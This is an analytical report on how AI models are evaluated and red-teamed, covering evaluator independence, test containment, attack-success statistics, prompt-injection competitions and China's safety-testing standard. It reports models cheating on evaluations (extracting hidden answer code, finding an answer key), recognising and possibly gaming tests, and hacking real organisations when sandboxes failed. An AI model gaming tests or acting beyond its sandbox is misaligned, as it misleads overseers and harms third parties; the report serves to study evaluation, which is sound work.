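A test covers only the situations that the tester thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that test results become even less accurate when a model acts on its own or alongside other models.

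### Money, secrets and the last word

Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, when announcing the deal, said pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

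A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that losing the evaluation fee would probably do it little harm, but losing the wider partnership might do more.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it does not need the developers' money, but it still needs their permission. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack. But they also said that their judgement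 calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were affected by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

Confidentiality terms can matter more than pay. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but details of how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

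METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. At the top of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot see it.

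Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, adding to the risk METR was worried about. Anthropic did let METR publish an unwelcome opinion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

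Developers also have reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, once trying to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive and treats both events as near misses.

Testing on a few subjects requires a security clearance, not just a confidentiality agreement. To judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester has to know the right answer, which is a state secret. Testers with clearance can seldom publish this work. A general duty of external testing would have to leave these subjects to governments or to evaluators they have cleared.

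### Researchers without an invitation

Most people who find flaws in chatbots have no contract with the developer. Their tests may break its terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. The company can close their accounts, and testers in the United States may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. US courts have narrowed that law since 2021, and breaking a website's terms is probably not a crime in itself, but the remaining legal uncertainty may still deter some testers, such as graduate students.

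In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue them for their research, and under a technical safe harbour, they would not lose their accounts for it. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by the prompts alone, Longpre and colleagues also suggested that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or that someone independent hear appeals against suspensions.

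The EU's Code contains a version of both promises, but these apply only to signatories. Elsewhere, protection depends on each company's policy. In their open letter, the evaluators also ask for protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, according to Reuters.

A company's promise, where one exists, can't bind a prosecutor or waive the claims of third parties whom the research harms. Third-party claims hardly mattered when chatbots only wrote text, but they matter more now that a model under test can act on the internet.

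### When the test does the damage

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cyber evaluations run with a contractor. The test environments should have been sealed off from the internet but were wrongly configured. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Tom's Guide reported that METR was investigating by October.

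AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet during its own testing, across 10 of 122 runs. METR wrote in August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

These events complicate the case for more testing. The best tests of hacking ability use a capable model with its safeguards off, a clear instruction to attack and plenty of time. If containment fails, the test becomes a real attack. A law that increased the number of tests without setting rules for containment would make such attacks more likely, and the victims would be organisations that never agreed to take part. At a minimum, each evaluation needs a check from outside the test environment that the model can't reach the internet, a person watching who can stop the run, and an agreement in advance on who tells the victims. The contract between the developer and its contractor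 should also settle who is liable, so that neither can blame the other if a test takes down a third party's servers.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

On 12 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company alongside its staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner and acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text that calls for independent evaluation but does not set out how to do it.

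Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. Two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

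Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. It also set out three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and the widest access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the first tier, so Anthropic could still block publication of its review of the company's work on chemical and biological weapons.

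OpenAI took longer to name its assessors, and before it did, it fired three safety employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study its models' alignment or its safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role closer to consultancy than to inspection.

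Apollo's terms are the best documented. The comparison below draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. For Anthropic, it draws on Reuters and on Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
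| What they can see | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Staff they can talk to | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to treat them as colleagues | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
| What is withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
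| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact the evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to walk the promise back quietly. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

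The Apollo arrangement is useful and offers more than any developer did a year earlier. But it falls short of employee-like access because it requires a list of approved colleagues, which an employee would not need.

### Compulsory or by invitation?

Voluntary access has been uneven. Leading developers promised in 2023 to let the UK institute test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given the institute access before a release. When OpenAI's embedded programme fell short of Altman's pledge two years later, critics could complain but nobody could enforce the pledge. A legal duty to provide access would be enforceable, would cover developers who never volunteer, and would free evaluators from the fear of losing access after a harsh report.

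Companies have sometimes voluntarily given outside experts deeper access than a regulator has obtained. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The European Commission can demand as much access as an employee has, but it has yet to announce an evaluation. Public pressure also worked quickly. In about ten days, Anthropic went from seeking editorial control, according to Reuters, to letting METR publish without a veto.

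A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows what a compulsory test should contain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify. An auditor would be certifying statements with no clear meaning. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their judgement and rival companies can learn from one another. On this view, a testing requirement written too early could make today's weak methods law, and companies would then train their models to pass.

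Cotra's argument is a much stronger objection to requiring verdicts from evaluators than to requiring developers to give them access. A statute could require developers to give a qualified evaluator access, for a minimum time, to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and let the evaluator choose the methods. It could also give evaluators the right to disclose, as METR did, that a redaction weakened their findings. Such a statute would have changed little in AISI's test of Astra, which OpenAI allowed without being required to, but it would have mattered for OpenAI's embedded programme, where the company chose the assessors and approved the staff they could speak to.

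Such a law would still have to address McCandlish's worry about roadmaps. The EU's answer, the nearly unredacted Model Report, protects trade secrets and gives the evidence to someone with legal powers. Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to examine the same evidence and disagree, but the Model Report does not give them that chance.

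## Why red-team results are hard to compare

Even when a law gives outside evaluators access to a model, regulators still have to interpret the results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the same runs produced estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If a law banned models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be allowed under the first estimate and banned under the other two.

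METR was measuring ability, while red-teamers often attack safeguards. But both have to reduce many transcripts to one number, and the method can affect that number as much as the model does.

### Three scores from the same runs

METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

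| How METR scores a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each rule has a flaw. A model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for copying the answer. Excluding such runs removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative for METR, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

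METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

### One per cent or 63 per cent

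If a single attempt to get a forbidden answer works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For the same model, one tester could therefore report an attack success rate of 1% per attempt, while another could report 63% by counting a forbidden request as a success if any of 100 attempts works. With 392 attempts per request, the second rate rises to 98%.

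Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The 89% was based on the most promising of 392 answers to each harmful request, while the 31% was based on a single answer to each. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment.

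The researchers also tested Llama 2, an old model from Meta, without using any attack. They set the model to give unusually random answers and sent it each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times. For 83% of the requests, an automated judge marked at least one answer as a success. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 elaborate attacks scored 88% on the same model, and many of the others scored far lower. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated attempts.

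A regulator can't convert a per-attempt success rate into a per-request rate without the results for each request. If every request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, 100 attempts at each request will succeed on about 63% of them. If instead one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average per-attempt rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each request will succeed on only 1% of them. Which rate matters depends on the threat. The per-request rate matters if a criminal has unlimited free retries, but the per-attempt rate is more relevant if the company closes accounts after three suspicious prompts.

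Large public competitions produce the same ambiguity. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK's AISI and others, describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces, such as shops and clinics. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times (3.4%). The organisers' headline rate, calculated per user session, was 12.7%. The rate was 100% when counted by type of forbidden behaviour, because participants got every model to perform every forbidden behaviour at least once.

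### When every attack fails

A test that finds no failures still leaves the model's failure rate uncertain. If a tester with an ordinary account tries 300 attacks and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than about 1% of the time. This is because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent tests. Over a million uses as risky as the tests, that limit still allows up to about 10,000 failures.

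The shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests. Drug regulators require the same calculation when a suspected side effect never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The calculation doesn't account for how hard anyone looked. For any claim that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

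*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security firm's research lab, applies this arithmetic to AI. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tests with no failures, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.001% takes almost 300,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520, so a perfect score on it leaves room for a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. That rate may be acceptable for requests for rude jokes, but it is not reassuring for requests for help with a pathogen.

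Comparing two models takes more tests than measuring the failure rate of one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, which they seldom are. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. With 25 variants per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, AdvBench's 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur also points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the previous answer, has run one trial, not 100.

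One skilled campaign can still be more informative than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Failing to break a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. If the team breaks 85% of acceptable models, that failure is only 1.5 times as likely. A regulator could estimate these rates by testing the team on models with known faults. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers find the fault.

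### Who decides that an attack worked

Researchers with thousands of answers to mark usually use software, which may check the answers against a list of refusal phrases or use a trained classifier or another language model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on the software to define harm.

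Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same set of answers from two small, older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Llama-2 scored as more vulnerable with one judge, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3, but less vulnerable with another, at 3.5% against 7.7%. A human reader found little difference, with 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

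Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. A model asked for fake news might write an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. A check for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse, while a person may see no harm in it. Other disagreements are plain errors. The judge that marked Llama-3 down flagged 34 answers that the human reader did not, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

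The human figures are not the truth either, because the first author was the only human reader. For weapons and hacking, this reader counted an answer as harmful even if its steps would not work. A regulator who cares about actual danger might not count such an answer.

Errors by the judge also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and an attack collects 1,000 answers to each request. The attack will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with it on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. On a balanced selection of these answers, other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. The study left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, so it covers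 mostly hard cases and does not show that judges do this badly on plain refusals.

Red-team scores can mislead even when the judge's accuracy is known. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers. Because half the answers are failures, the expected score is the average of those two rates, 46%. On the second system, the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, for an expected score of 60%. The second system looks less safe, although both fail equally often.

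The EU's Code guarantees officials only five random samples, which is too few to check a judge's accuracy. A judge that is wrong a fifth of the time would still get all five right about one time in three.

### Attackers, versions and filters

A success rate also depends on who is attacking. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a later competition on the Gray Swan platform, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Participants hid instructions in the emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads and tried to make it do something harmful without telling its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

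Even this ranking needs care, although every model faced the same 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in most models but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models at the top and bottom of the table ran under different settings. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants could choose which anonymised model to attack, but the researchers found that most models faced a similar number of attackers, which makes the gap between top and bottom harder to dismiss. Participants could also see the agent's whole conversation in advance, which a real attacker rarely can, so the rates are closer to a worst case for a single message than to a forecast of real attacks.

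The choice of tasks can affect red-team results more than any other factor. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 in which about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one. A developer who wanted a reassuringly low success rate for attackers could get one by testing against the last challenge alone.

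Results also depend on what the testers attacked. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of attacks and a separate filter stops 95% of those answers, the product on sale fails on 1% of attacks. A report could correctly give either figure. METR had access to both Sol's final version and a "railfree" one, and a result can't be compared with others unless it names the version tested.

### Models that notice the test

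In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects this and other evidence that models recognise tests. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being tested in about 9% of transcripts. Anthropic also found signs of recognition in a model's internal activity in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. A tester who reads only the written reasoning will probably miss some recognition, but the gap between 9% and 26% doesn't measure how much, because the figures come from different tests.

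It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly more often, and adding such reasoning made it do so less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

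*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, gives mixed evidence on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and more obvious hazards may have made the model both more suspicious and more cautious. In one run, however, a model wrote that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that the expected action in the test was to pour the hazardous liquid, and poured it.

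Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how a model's ability to recognise tests could make a pass mark unreliable. Suppose a law allows a model to scheme in at most 10% of cases, and tests find 5%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when it recognises a test, its real rate is 25% and it should have failed. Repeating the test does not help, because the extra runs share the same bias. But if a model does something dangerous during a test, the finding that it can do so holds even if it recognised the test.

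### What a trial with people adds

A red-teamer can show that a model explains a laboratory procedure correctly, but that doesn't establish whether a beginner could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on tasks that represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

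Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI gave no clear benefit, even though models had outscored experts on written tests of such work. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The group with AI still tended to get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

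The trial had only nine completions in total, too few for firm conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have slightly reduced novices' chances or more than doubled them, so the trial could not have shown whether the models exceeded a regulatory limit set at a doubling.

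The trial was also slow. Participants spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the results came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Developers released two new models during the trial, and the team added them for the final weeks. A trial like this can't fit into the EU Code's 20 business days, so it is better suited to checking every year or two whether the faster tests measure the right thing.

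### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed red-teaming when governments had just begun to rely on it and found little agreement on what it involved. They accepted that companies could use it effectively in private, but argued that offering it as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argued that testers focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models and that red-teaming was only a small part of the tools needed.

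Practitioners have good reasons to red-team despite these problems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, concedes that scepticism about current methods is healthy, but defends imitating real attacks on whole products because benchmarks of the model alone miss some of the risks. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise success rates but exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof". For example, a tester who gets a model to reveal a patient's records has found a real fault, however many attempts it took. The organisers of the 2026 competition gave each company the successful attacks on its models, which the company could then use to work on repairs.

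Critics are right to object when companies present a clean red-team result as proof of safety, but red-teaming is still useful for finding faults. Finding a fault isn't enough for a regulator to judge a model, because a rule that failed any model after one successful attack would have failed all 22 models in the 2025 competition and all 13 in 2026. A more useful rule would count an attack against the model only if it succeeded within a set amount of effort, and that limit should be far higher for weapons than for rude jokes. Rules with fixed pass marks, like China's, must still specify the attackers, the judge and the model version, and draft standards have not yet settled how.

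Regulators can also use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. If one team finds 20 faults, another independently finds 15, and three are the same, a standard method from wildlife counting gives a total of about 100 (20 times 15, divided by three), of which about 68 are still undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults.

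Both calculations need raw counts, which companies already have. Kaur looked at nine public safety documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests.

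## China's fixed test and its incident-reporting deadlines

China has gone further than the EU or any US state in specifying a test for AI models in advance. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out how many questions a company should prepare for its model, how many to sample, and what share of the answers must be acceptable. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, the same day as new rules that give operators of computer networks between one and four hours to report a serious incident.

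The standard builds on TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, which sell the kind of service the standard covers, helped draft the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has translated both documents. The numbers below come from those translations, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) for the older text and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) for the newer one.

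The test has no computing threshold. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and mainly to those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A small company's chatbot therefore faces the same test as a frontier model. The test does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Three banks of questions

The company compiles the questions itself, in three banks.

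| Bank | Minimum size | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Of the 31 risks, eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the state, harm to the national image, and the promotion of violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individuals' rights, including privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

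The general bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

The third question bank keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. It covers 13 topics, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. For example, a model might have to refuse to write a leaflet calling for the government's overthrow, but explain how the National People's Congress passes a law.

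Companies should update the banks at least once a month. Neither text specifies how many questions to change, so a company that replaced five out of 2,000 could claim to have made the update.

### One assessment, worked through

A hypothetical company, Willow, wants to launch a text chatbot. It first checks its training data. People inspect 4,000 random items, of which at most 160 (4%) may contain a listed risk. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data, and at most 2% of that sample may contain a listed risk.

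Willow next asks the model 1,000 questions drawn from its general bank. Its reviewers find a listed risk in 68 answers, for a pass rate of 93.2%. Software then checks the answers to a second draw of 1,000 questions and finds 81 bad ones, for a pass rate of 91.9%. Both results are within the limit of 100 bad answers.

Willow's chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, three more than the minimum. But Willow fails the assessment because the chatbot also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15.

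Willow's engineers retrain the model to refuse less often and then repeat all the checks, since the change may also lead it to produce more banned content. The number of bad answers rises to 83 in the human check and 94 in the software check. The model now refuses 286 of the questions it should refuse and 13 of those it should answer. Willow passes this part of the assessment, though by a smaller margin on banned content than before.

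### Who runs it, and how far it binds

TC260-003 lets the company run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If the company runs it, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the assessment's legal part must sign the report. The legal representative may sign in two of these roles. Willow's own staff could therefore write the questions, draw the sample, mark the answers and sign the result. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluators unless an exemption applies.

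China's Interim Measures of 2023 require companies to assess and register services that could shape public opinion, in practice before a public launch. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that TC260-003 gave the assessment in Article 17 of those Measures a clear standard. The company submits its assessment report when it registers. If it builds on another company's model, that model must already be registered. The authorities may also use the standard to judge a service themselves.

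The numbers are less binding than they look, partly because the "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. The main text sets the 90% pass rate, but the question banks, sample sizes and two refusal rates are in an appendix headed "for reference". In TC260-003, the pass marks were requirements, while the minimum bank sizes and monthly updates were recommendations that could not change the overall result.

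Under TC260-003, missing a requirement didn't automatically keep a service off the market. A company could report the failure and explain how it planned to fix it, or show that another measure worked equally well. The authorities then had to decide how to treat a service that only partly met the requirements. Companies that want to register still have good reason to treat the numerical requirements as mandatory. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

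### What the test measures well

The procedure makes red-team results easier to compare by fixing the sample size and listing what counts as a failure. The 90% applies to the model's raw output, so a company cannot raise its score by adding a filter that catches bad answers afterwards. Companies must also reassess a model after important updates. If Willow keeps most of its questions the same, it can see whether a new version produces more banned content than the last.

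Comparisons between companies are much weaker, because each company uses its own questions and TC260-003 sets no minimum accuracy for the software that checks answers. A model whose true pass rate is exactly 90% would pass a single check about half the time, and the standard does not limit how many samples a company may draw before it reports one.

Companies can also train for the test. The 2025 standard suggests collecting questions that make the model produce risky answers, using them to improve the model, and testing again. This is a sensible way to repair faults, but the requirements do not exclude those questions from the bank used for scoring. A model could then score well because it was trained on the questions.

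### How a dangerous model could pass

The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, with no minimum for any one of them. Suppose a company's general bank has 2,000 questions, with only the minimum of 20 on each of the seven risks to individuals' rights. Those 140 questions are 7% of the bank. A model that failed all of them, including those about endangering someone's health, would still score about 93% if it passed all the others.

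None of the standard's 31 entries is dedicated to any of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must always assess. A question about making a nerve agent could fall under "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard doesn't require such a question, and a refusal wouldn't show how much the model could help a skilled chemist. The test also covers only what a model produces in response to a question, and an AI agent could break into a company's network without writing anything on the list.

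The Chinese test doesn't require anyone to adapt attacks to the model's answers or to fine-tune away its refusals. The 2025 standard deals with attackers mainly by requiring companies to check models for hidden backdoors and monitor what users type.

Companies must also act against users who repeatedly enter banned content. TC260-003 required measures such as suspending service after three such entries in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each company choose the number. A limit of five a day would hinder someone with one account who needs 300 attempts, but it would do little against someone with 100 accounts and nothing against someone running a downloaded copy of the model.

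### Chinese work on frontier risks

The older document, TC260-003, did tell companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on AI's possible use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But this passage is in Chapter 4, and the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could get full marks without testing for any of these risks. The requirements in the 2025 standard leave the passage out.

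China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses weapons and the loss of human control over AI. *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2025), a report from China's internet registry, lists it among the policy documents that form the basis of the country's AI governance. The Framework is guidance, with no pass mark or penalties of its own. Chinese developers may test for these dangers voluntarily, but neither the Framework nor the 2025 standard requires this before they register a chatbot.

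### Incident grades and deadlines

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued its National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures on 11 September 2025. They apply to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, says this is likely to include a wide range of companies in any industry.

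The Measures sort incidents into four grades. An incident belongs to one of the top three if it meets any of that grade's criteria. Some of the criteria appear below, and every figure is a minimum.

| | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
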